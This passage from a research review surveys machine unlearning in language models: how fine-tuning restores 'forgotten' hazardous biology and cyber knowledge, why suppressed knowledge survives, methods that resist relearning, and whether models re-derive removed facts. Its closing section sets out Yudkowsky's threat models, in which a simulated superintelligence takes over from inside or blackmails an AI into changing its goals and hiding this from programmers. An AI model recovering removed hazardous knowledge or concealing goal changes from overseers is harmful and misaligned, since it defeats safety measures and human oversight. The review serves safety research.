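| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that text more relevant to the unlearned topic tends to restore more of the lost knowledge. The last row, on famous people, fits this poorly. The highly relevant text was about films and celebrities and the medium-relevance text was about car brands, yet they restored almost the same amount. With NPO, the text about car brands restored slightly more.

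Yoon and colleagues found two problems with the comparison. BLUR's relearning sets differ in size, so a fixed number of passes through the data gives some models more updates than others. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When they gave every model the same number of updates and took its best score, the advantage of relevant text largely disappeared. Even the filler restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about Harry did.

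They argue that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject. They measured similarity of form by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

The researchers then made a model forget ten fictional authors, including Basil, and tried to bring back their full names by training it on two kinds of data. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil was born, so the training text contained Basil's full name. The other set asked for the full names of different authors. The first set's average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23, and the second's was 0.45.

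After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about Basil and the other forgotten authors brought back none of the names, but questions about different authors did bring names back after a few updates.

Unlearned knowledge seems to come back because most of the words in a forgotten answer belong to a template that many answers share. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", only the name is secret. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed the template words more than the names. Retraining on other authors restored the template, and the names came back with it. Refusals that depend on the first few words of an answer have a similar weakness.

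Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that no single template dominates. In their tests, names unlearned this way for at least 50 steps did not return. Paraphrasing also reduced the damage from unlearning, with an average score of 0.31 on the retain set instead of 0.16, though both scores are low.

These tests used invented authors and unusually rigid questions, and real knowledge comes in more varied sentences. Still, shared form could also help explain Deeb and Roger's result, since their retraining and test questions were all multiple choice. It also creates a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A company can screen customers' data for a subject the model was made to forget, but it would have little reason to reject ordinary questions with the same form as questions about that subject.

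### Why the knowledge survives

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the surviving knowledge inside unlearned models. They estimated how much each neuron, meaning a single number in the model's internal activity, contributes to a given answer:

influence = activity × change in p(answer) per unit of activity

A neuron with positive influence makes the answer more likely, and one with negative influence makes it less likely. In most of the models tested, unlearning mainly increased negative influence, whereas erasing the fact should have reduced positive influence. The neurons that supported the answer still worked, but others suppressed it more strongly. Further training can disrupt this suppression, so that the model gives the answer again.

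Another of their tests also suggests that knowledge remains after unlearning. They read the intermediate layers of a model unlearned with gradient difference and checked whether the correct answer was more likely there than a random wrong one. A model with no knowledge would favour the correct answer about half the time, but in some later layers this model did so only about 20% of the time. It could hardly avoid the correct answer so consistently without information about which answer was correct.

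Yang and colleagues then retrained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of the celebrity facts it had unlearned. Accuracy on the rest rose from zero to 68% after unlearning with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU and 18% with NPO. It rose to only 15% with their own method, SSIUU, which penalises growth in negative influence during unlearning.

The lower figures are hard to interpret because guessing again at random would score about 33% on these three-option questions. Accuracy started at zero because the researchers left out questions that the unlearned model had answered correctly by chance. The recovery after gradient ascent and RMU is well above 33%, but NPO's 18% could come from changed guesses.

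The same problem affects their test with benign data. After training on 1,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama model's accuracy was between 13 and 33% for all seven methods. SSIUU had the lowest accuracy at 13.3%, only slightly below RMU at 14.3%. The clearest recovery was in a Qwen model that had unlearned by gradient ascent, which reached 64%. Training on ordinary instructions can evidently restore a lot of knowledge, but the test can't measure how often it restores smaller amounts.

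Facts added by fine-tuning can return as well. In a test on invented authors with a forget set of 40 questions, the unlearning method RMU cut word overlap with the correct answers from 90% to 14%. Retraining on four of the questions raised it to 88% on the others. Questions about the same author share some information, so some of the recovery may have come from the retraining questions rather than from knowledge left in the weights.

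Xiao and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on principal components, which are the directions in which a model's internal activity varies. A few dominant components account for most of the variation between texts, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the activity along the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change along minor components.

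A simplified mathematical model of training predicts this pattern. If σ² is a component's variance, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant, then:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

Dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, so retraining on some facts also affects the others. Sentence templates are a plausible example, which would make this explanation compatible with the one based on form. It is also compatible with the one based on suppressing neurons, because a change could act through a few neurons and lie mostly along dominant components. No experiment here tests the explanations against one another.

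### Methods that last longer

If changes along dominant components are easy to reverse, a developer could try to unlearn along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues do this with minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the model's activity before computing the unlearning loss. They also combine MCU with CIR, an existing method that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

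The table shows the percentage of held-out questions the model answered correctly after unlearning and again after retraining on the other facts. The basic method, MLP Breaking, trains some of the model's components to give outputs unrelated to their original ones.

| | Hazardous cyber knowledge | Hazardous biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
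| with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| with both | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MCU helps only a little by itself, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. With both, the model's score on the test that earlier methods failed stays close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test falls by at most 1.3 percentage points from 65.1%.

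To test whether the choice of components matters, the researchers instead removed the same number of middle-ranking or random components. Accuracy on the cyber questions after retraining was then about 37%, compared with 31.6% when they removed the dominant ones.

JensUn, the method by Singh and colleagues that trains a model to answer "No idea", also lasts well. This is surprising, because it resembles refusal training. The difference may lie in how gently it starts. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of predictions that, unlike KL divergence, has an upper limit. If the model gives the target word a probability q, the two losses push on the model's output with these strengths:

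KL divergence: 2(1 − q)

Jensen–Shannon divergence: q(1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q)

At the start of training, the model is unlikely to answer "No idea". If the probability of that answer, q, is 0.01, KL divergence pushes the model toward it with a strength of 1.98, and Jensen–Shannon divergence with a strength of 0.05. Jensen–Shannon's weaker initial push does less damage to the rest of the model, so developers can train for longer.

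Singh and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 100 historical facts. They fine-tuned it either on unrelated data or on the retain set, which has other questions on the same topics. The table shows the percentage of facts the model could still give under worst-case scoring, compared with 76% for the original model.

| Method and unlearning steps | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After the retain set |
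|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL divergence, 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU, 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn, 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

After fine-tuning on unrelated data, JensUn stays at 3% whether unlearning ran for 200 steps, the default, or 400. Fine-tuning on the retain set is a harder test, and it raises the 200-step version to 23% while the 400-step version stays at 3%. Both versions look equally good straight after unlearning, so a developer who skipped the harder test would have no reason to train for longer.

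RMU also does fairly well here, although it failed Deeb and Roger's test. The difference is probably due to the retraining data, since neither the unrelated data nor the retain set contains any forgotten facts.

Singh and colleagues gave JensUn a test closer to Deeb and Roger's. They retrained the model on the unlearned questions from two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 5% of those 60 questions after 200 steps and 15%, or nine questions, after 1,000. In another test, they took a model that had unlearned the Salem witch trials and retrained it on up to half of the 20 questions. It recovered at most one of the remaining answers. Storing the weights at lower precision did not bring back the forgotten facts.

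JensUn greatly slows relearning, but the rise from 5 to 15% suggests the model may still hold some of the knowledge. The default training set has five paraphrases of each question, which fits the advice to vary the form of the forget set. If the rival methods trained on the same set, paraphrasing can't fully explain the slower relearning, because the model trained with gradient difference still regained about half the facts.

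Choi and colleagues keep the loss the same and change how training updates the weights. Standard training scales the update to each weight separately, although the weights of a language model form matrices that work as a unit. Their spectral method splits the gradient of each matrix, which contains the direction and size of the proposed change, into three parts:

G = UΣVᵀ

Here U and V describe a set of directions, and Σ lists how strong the gradient is along each one. The ideal spectral update leaves out Σ:

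change in weights = −η × UVᵀ

η is the step size. Strong and weak directions now move by the same amount, whereas following the gradient directly would mostly change the strong ones. Computing this exactly is too slow for large models, so the researchers use approximations.

In one experiment, researchers made models forget 20 invented authors, then fine-tuned them on a random tenth of the forgotten questions. They measured recovery by how short an opening the model needed to reproduce the rest of an answer. With each of the unlearning methods gradient difference, NPO and RMU, models recovered less of the forgotten material after spectral updates than after standard ones. NPO with spectral updates stayed close to a model that had never seen the invented authors.

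The benefit may come from changing minor components more, though Choi and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Their relearning test used facts the models had learned by fine-tuning, so it may overstate how well the method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

### Comparison with never learning the subject

A model that relearns a subject in 50 steps may have kept the knowledge, or the subject may be easy to learn. Deeb and Roger give this ambiguity as a reason for preferring their own test. Comparing the model's relearning speed with that of a model that never learned the subject helps distinguish the two explanations.

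Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made this comparison with models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They tried to keep biology out in three ways. A weak filter left out articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Their own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains on all the articles but confines biology to a part of the model that they can delete:

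1. They reserve a small part of each layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads.
2. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved weights change.
3. On some of the other articles, they switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They also applied RMU to a model that had learned biology normally. Then they fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

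| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up about 137 million tokens of the Wikipedia data. The strictly filtered model needed about two thirds that amount, which suggests it learned the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed less than a tenth, so it had almost certainly kept most of its knowledge.

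SGTM's match with the strict filter may slightly overstate its resistance to relearning. The SGTM model was a little worse at predicting text in general, and a weaker model can take longer to learn anything. In the later stages, it relearned biology at about the same rate as a weak-filter model that predicted text equally well.

SGTM's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling mistakes, which are a serious problem for filters. Shilov and colleagues cite the biology classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. It caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, and using it discarded over 8% of the training data. A filter that flagged fewer documents would discard less data but miss more of the relevant documents.

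With SGTM, unlabelled text about the subject being removed still tends to change mostly the weights reserved for that subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The other weights learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would from about one million tokens. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM slowed general learning by about 6%.

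These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also withstood fine-tuning better than unlearned ones, so this experiment isn't the only evidence for filtering's advantage.

Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness as those filtered models, which could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. A model trained on no text about Basil will still answer questions about him if a user pastes in his biography. A developer who wants the model to avoid discussing him even then would also have to train it to refuse.

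## Can a model work out again what was removed?

A model can often recover a removed fact from other facts it retains. It can sometimes infer things that no training document states, though less reliably. It is much less clear whether a model could rediscover a whole concept. Researchers have kept large subjects out of some models' training data, but those models are small, and the most capable models have been trained on text about nearly everything.

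A company can prevent relearning by never letting anyone fine-tune its model, but the model can still re-derive what was removed by combining other things it knows.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose training has removed from a model the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. The model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. Anyone who extracts those two facts can work out the missing one, assuming Wyatt is not Camila's stepchild.

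Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use this family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* to define a stricter goal, which they call deep unlearning. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed, R a set of logical rules, and Ω everything that follows from a set of facts under those rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if:

k ∉ Ω(K − U, R)

In other words, k no longer follows from what the model retains. To forget Camila's child, the model also has to forget either her husband or Wyatt's father, and the same goes for every other route to the fact, such as one through Wyatt's sister. A set of removals is minimal if putting any one of them back makes the fact deducible again. A fact often has several minimal sets, so the researchers score each method against the set it came closest to completing:

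recall = facts removed from the minimal set / all facts in the minimal set

accuracy = facts kept outside the minimal set / all facts outside the minimal set

Researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules about families, and fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts. They then tried to remove one relationship at a time with four unlearning methods. No method, on any model, reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the other facts. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which kept 77% of them at a recall of at least 0.8.

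So in forgetting one relationship, the model also lost nearly a quarter of its other knowledge about these people. None of that loss was necessary, because the accuracy score excludes the facts that had to be removed. The loss was greatest for family facts. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

Even a recall of 0.8 is a generous standard. Any set of removals that blocks every deduction contains a minimal set, so a recall below 1 means that the fact still follows from what is left. (Strictly, this holds only if the researchers compare against every minimal set, and they used a sample.)

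### Facts that follow only probably

Most real knowledge doesn't come with strict rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore looked for looser connections in facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. They asked models whether each fact was true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers, and measured uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each answer. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, 1 when two answers share it equally, and about 1.58 when all three do. The researchers count a fact as known if the model picks "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1.

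One fact the model was supposed to forget was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. The table shows the model's entropy for this fact and two related ones.

| Fact | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| B+H Architects created Brookfield Place | 0.252 | 1.127 |
| B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.110 | 0.441 |

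The model no longer seems able to name the building's creator when asked directly. But it retains the facts that the firm is known for its connection with a certain property company and that this company owns the building. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, could infer the missing fact from these two. The inference isn't certain, because an architecture firm can be known for its work with a company without having designed every building the company owns. Still, a good guess may be enough for someone trying to recover the fact.

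The judge rated how strongly each forgotten fact followed from what the model retained, from 0 to 5. The researchers scored unlearning by the proportional drop in this rating. They compared these results with scores based on the target fact alone, for 200 facts in each of two models with seven or eight billion parameters. Counting related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most tests and by over 30% in more than half. For example, the score for one version of SCRUB on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.715 to 0.516.

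Some of the largest percentage drops come from methods that had hardly worked in the first place, so they matter less than they seem to. A fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is 74%, but both scores are too low to count as forgetting. The methods that scored best even with related facts included usually did so by damaging the model's knowledge of everything closely related to the removed facts.

Both of these studies do the deduction outside the unlearned model, using a list of rules for the invented families and o4-mini for the real facts. They show that the model still has the facts needed for the deduction, but not that it would combine them itself. Qian and colleagues' indirect questions are better evidence that a model would, because the unlearned models had to do the reasoning themselves and often succeeded.

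### Breaking the paths

If retained facts lead back to a forgotten one, a developer can try to find those paths and break them. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, do this with a method called DUMIC. Suppose a model should forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter books, are siblings. The method has three steps:

1. *Search.* Ask the model about Ron, then about everyone it mentions, and so on, looking for chains of facts that lead to Ginny. The search also decodes the model's intermediate layers for names that the model did not write in its answer.
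2. *Select.* Have a judge model discard the chains that don't support the target fact, and drop facts that the model doesn't hold with confidence.
3. *Sever.* Find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, where the cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. Unlearn those facts together with the target.

If the only chain of facts runs through Ron and Ginny's father, Arthur, the method has to remove either the fact that he is Ron's father or the fact that he is Ginny's. If the model assigns a probability of 90% to the first and 80% to the second, the method would have to remove the second.

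In the Gemma model, decoding the intermediate layers raised the number of valid chains from 828 to 1,376, and the share of targets with at least one chain from 76% to 93%. These layers evidently held useful associations that were missing from the model's answers, so a developer who relied on the answers would miss some of the chains.

The researchers used this method to remove 100 facts about Harry Potter from each of two models. The table shows their results with the unlearning method NPO. A forgetting score of 1 means unlearning broke every known path to the facts. The next column shows the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same, and the last shows the score on a reasoning test.

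| What the model had to unlearn | Forgetting | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3.5-27B* | | | |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Target facts only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| *Gemma4-31B* | | | |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Target facts only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
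| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

Gemma's perfect forgetting score is meaningless because the model had stopped working. The minimum cut avoids this. In Qwen it breaks most of the paths, but it changes 22% of the neighbouring answers, compared with 11% when the model unlearns only the targets. In Gemma it does almost no extra damage to neighbouring facts but leaves far more paths intact.

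The method gets weaker as the list of targets grows. Averaged over five unlearning methods, Qwen's forgetting score was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers think the search may have found a smaller share of the paths to the added targets. An unwanted topic could easily involve thousands of facts. The score also counts only paths on a map the researchers built from the books, so paths missing from the map don't affect it.

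Better searching would not eliminate the loss of harmless knowledge. If several true and harmless facts together imply the target, at least one of them must be removed too. For example, a model that retains the whole Weasley family tree can work out who Ron's sister is. The loss may be acceptable for a few facts about one private person, but it grows with every connection between the unwanted subject and the rest of the model's knowledge.

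### Clues spread over many documents

The facts in these studies are ones that a model can state. A model may also infer a fact from many small clues in its training data, even if no single clue reveals the fact. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the clues are there and not in the prompt. It could be a problem for data filtering, since a filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave the clues.

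Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their best-known experiment, they gave Paris a code name such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples of the rough distance or direction between it and other cities. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The training data never named or described the hidden city. When asked which city the code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time across Paris and four other hidden cities.

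The model could also use the answer. When asked to choose a typical food of the hidden city, with the other options all coming from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%. It did all this without writing any reasoning first.

The table shows GPT-3.5's results on all five tasks.

| Hidden information | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The city behind a code name | Distances and directions to known cities | Named correctly 56% of the time |
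| The bias of a coin | Results of single flips | Low accuracy, but enough signal to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 runs |
| The function behind a code name | Single inputs and outputs | Correct definitions for most simple functions, trouble with more complex ones |
| Two unnamed functions used at random | Sets of three inputs and outputs | Poor, though better than guessing |
| Variables equal to 0 or 1 | Whether sums of several variables are odd or even | 80% probability on the correct values |

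Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked much worse than training on them. GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city, coin and odd-or-even tasks this way. The model therefore probably inferred the hidden information during training, so the inference could not have appeared in a reasoning trace.

Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. Real clues would be mixed with a lot of irrelevant text, and nobody would have arranged them around a code name. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and both models are now several generations old.

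In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a related skill, abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation of an observation, such as that it has probably rained if the lawn is wet. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross always gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in one of these styles, as if it had written the replies, and asked for its name. It reliably gave the right name only for Pangolin's style. After seeing Axolotl's style, it was *less* likely to answer "Axolotl" than before.

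### Recognising Paris or inventing it

A simple mechanism may explain how a model can name Paris from distances. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning a small set of added weights in one layer. They found that these weights shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction whatever text it was reading.

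Instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers then trained only a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activity wherever the code name appeared. With this vector alone, the model could answer questions about the hidden city. The researchers suggest that the model already has a concept of the city, which it uses for questions about topics such as food and countries, and that training only moves the code name towards that concept.

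If that is right, the experiments show a model linking a new label to a concept it had already learned, in this case Paris. This is a problem for unlearning methods that suppress a concept but leave it in the weights, since scattered clues might lead the model back to it. The experiments are weaker evidence about concepts the model never learned, because training would have no existing concept to move towards.

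The explanation isn't conclusive, though. Treutlein and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 learn functions such as x + 883, and the model is unlikely to have had a ready-made concept for that function. It more likely combined addition with the number 883, both of which it knew. A model might recover a missing concept in the same way if the concept is a simple combination of familiar ones.

The effect is also easy to disrupt. When the researchers working with Gemma added trainable weights to every layer instead of one, the model almost completely failed to identify the cities and functions. The training method may therefore matter as much as the clues in the data.

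### A test of rediscovery

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a direct test of whether a model can recover a concept from first principles. Yang's interest is in scientific discovery. When a model proves a theorem, it is hard to know whether it reasoned its way there or remembered the proof. The proposed test would remove the theorem from the model and see whether the model can find it again:

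1. Choose a result that a computer can check, such as a theorem of moderate difficulty or an algorithm for searching text.
2. List everything that would give it away, including paraphrases, proofs, code, and the intermediate results that lead to it. Yang calls this list the forget-closure.
3. Unlearn the whole list, then check for leaks with reworded questions, probes of the model's internal activity, and small fine-tuning runs.
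4. Give the model basic axioms and tools, and ask it to derive the result. A proof checker or a hidden set of tests decides whether it has succeeded.

Yang outlines pilot studies but did not run any. The third step would also be difficult with current unlearning methods, which do not reliably remove even one family relationship cleanly.

The proposal also shows a limit of deep unlearning. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so by Wu and colleagues' definition, a model that still has the axioms hasn't deeply unlearned the theorem. Deeply unlearning it would require removing the axioms, and much of mathematics with them. Yang has to draw a line somewhere between intermediate results, which the model must forget, and axioms, which it may keep. Wherever that line falls, the model can still in principle derive the theorem, and the only protection is that the derivation is long and hard to find.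 That protection weakens as models get better at reasoning.

It takes less work to leave the knowledge in the model and disguise the question. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. But a model may still recognize the discovery, much as GPT-3.5 identified "City 50337", so we can't tell from a correct answer whether it derived the solution or remembered it.

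### Models that have read only old text

Models trained only on old documents avoid that problem, at least in principle. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 can't have learned about the helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines from its training data, so if it produced either idea, it would have derived it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge.

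*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, the largest such model its makers knew of in April 2026. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

Keeping out later text proved difficult even with such a clear criterion. Some documents have the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers trained a classifier to detect anachronisms and filtered the data with it. An earlier seven-billion-parameter version could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

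Modern AI tools are another source of modern information. The most accurate programs for reading scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts into the text, so the researchers used older software that makes many more mistakes. In their tests, training on its raw output was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. To turn Talkie into a chatbot, they used Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. Willison (2026), a programmer who tried the model when it came out, notes that the chat version "isn't entirely pure" for this reason.

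Leaks are also hard to measure. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models of this kind with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Leaks can go undetected when the questions are about earlier events, because the model may have learned the answers from a modern history book.

The closest thing to a rediscovery test in the Talkie report is a programming test. The researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text several short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, and larger models did better. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For example, when the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the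 alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. It is still far from inventing the computer, and the prompt supplied the programming language. The models did far worse than models trained on the modern web, whose training data includes code.

In a more ambitious test, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a family of models, on text from before quantum theory. The models mostly failed to work out quantum theory, though they produced fragments of quantum ideas. The model page *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a strict version with 3.29 billion parameters, which Hla built because the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". Fragments from models built on the standard base are therefore hard to interpret, since they could come from that data.

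Failures are no easier to interpret. These models are small, and many of their training documents are full of scanning errors. Talkie scores below a modern model of the same design and training compute, even without the questions that would make no sense in 1930. If it can't invent the helicopter, the idea may be impossible to work out from what was known in 1930, or the model may be too weak to invent much at all.

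### Whether a model can make the leap

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that size isn't the main problem, using general relativity as a test case. Before Einstein, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the evidence almost perfectly. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so this process would not have led it to replace Newton's theory. It also could not have deduced Einstein's starting assumptions, because deduction only draws conclusions from assumptions already made.

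That leaves abduction, which here means inventing a new explanation. Zahavy believes that Einstein did this by imagining physical experiences, and that language models are structurally incapable of it because they have no physical experience to draw on. To fix this, he proposes connecting them to realistic simulations of the physical world.

He concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the assumptions available to Einstein in 1915, and that it could notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. The last step of his argument is the weakest. Einstein's use of physical imagination doesn't show that nobody could reach the same result without it, and a system able to find contradictions in physics has a reason to look for new assumptions even if its predictions are nearly perfect.

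AI systems were already finding new mathematics when Zahavy wrote. He describes how AlphaProof reached silver-medal level in 2024 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and how GPT-5 and other systems reached gold-medal level in 2025. Another system, Aristotle, produced verified solutions to open research questions. An open question has no known answer that a system could have memorized, so solving one is better evidence of re-derivation than a competition score.

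Zahavy counts all of this as deduction, since a proof follows from premises already accepted. That is a fair defence of his narrow claim about physics. But the rules of logic don't determine which argument to try, so a mathematician has to think of one from an enormous number of possibilities. "Deduction" in this broad sense includes much of what people usually call invention.

The narrow claim offers little protection for topic avoidance anyway. People have usually already reached the concept that a developer wants to remove, often from premises that the developer wants the model to keep. To recover the concept, a model may only need to search well among the consequences of what it knows, and Aristotle's solutions show that AI systems can do this even when nobody has found the answer before.

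But proving theorems is a favourable case, because the system gets a precisely stated question and its developers want it to find the answer. Talkie and GPT-1900 lacked the later concepts, but nobody had trained them to avoid those concepts either.

So neither the mathematical results nor the old-text models test whether a capable model can re-derive a concept it was trained to avoid. Avoidance training could make the model avoid reasoning that leads to the concept, which would make rediscovery less likely than its general ability suggests. Or it could affect only the concept's familiar names and phrasings, and the model might then reach the same idea by a new route without avoiding it. Researchers could test this by running Yang's trial on a large model, using long problems where the missing concept would be useful but isn't requested in the prompt.

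## Can a future system be committed never to model particular agents?

No known method could guarantee that a capable AI never models particular agents, and simply blocking the subject would probably fail. A partial block might still help, because the danger depends on how closely the AI models such an agent and what it does afterwards.

### The hazards of modelling a distant superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and a distant one is a superintelligence that some alien civilisation may have built. On Arbital, Yudkowsky lists four things that could go wrong if an AI on Earth tried to model one:

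- *Escape.* To predict a hostile superintelligence, the AI may have to run something very like it, and the simulated mind could take over from inside.
- *False surroundings.* The AI may conclude that it is probably living in a simulation, and act on whatever the simulators want it to believe.
- *Blackmail.* The AI may predict that a distant agent will do something terrible unless the AI changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers.
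- *Mindcrime.* A detailed model of an alien civilisation could contain conscious beings, and the AI could harm them just by running the model.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains how the belief in a simulation could arise. Suppose programmers build an AI to do what they want, and it identifies them as whatever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could run N copies of this AI, all with the same experiences. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, then:

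p(original) = 1 / (N + 1)

If the superintelligence ran a million simulated copies of the AI, the AI would be almost certain that a simulator causes its keystrokes, and it would try to do what the simulator wants. The superintelligence doesn't have to run the copies if the AI expects it to. The attack depends on the AI's model of the superintelligence, so an AI without such a model would be immune.

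### Epistemic exclusion

Yudkowsky gave this kind of limit its general name in *Epistemic exclusion*, a short page last edited in 2015. An epistemic exclusion would keep an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or allow it only a restricted kind of model. Ideally it would also be reflectively stable, meaning the AI would not want to remove the limit after examining its own design.

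Yudkowsky's example is an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but has no information about what is in your basement and no goal of finding out. But the basement's contents affect other things, such as the electricity bill, the smell in the kitchen and what you buy. An AI trained to predict those things would do better with an internal variable that tracks the contents. That variable might not technically be a model of the basement, but it would serve the same purpose. Yudkowsky expects many naive designs to end up with such a variable.

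It is no easier to keep an AI from knowing a mathematical fact. Suppose an AI must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits add up to nine, so the number is divisible by nine, and the AI would have to ignore this simple test whenever it saw 333. It's also unclear what it should do when someone asks it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1).

According to Yudkowsky, nobody at the time had investigated how to build a stable exclusion, but he concedes that a practical one could be far from perfect. An AI might be safe enough if it knew that aliens might exist but never worked out what one would do. It wouldn't need to have zero information about aliens while making the best possible predictions about everything else.

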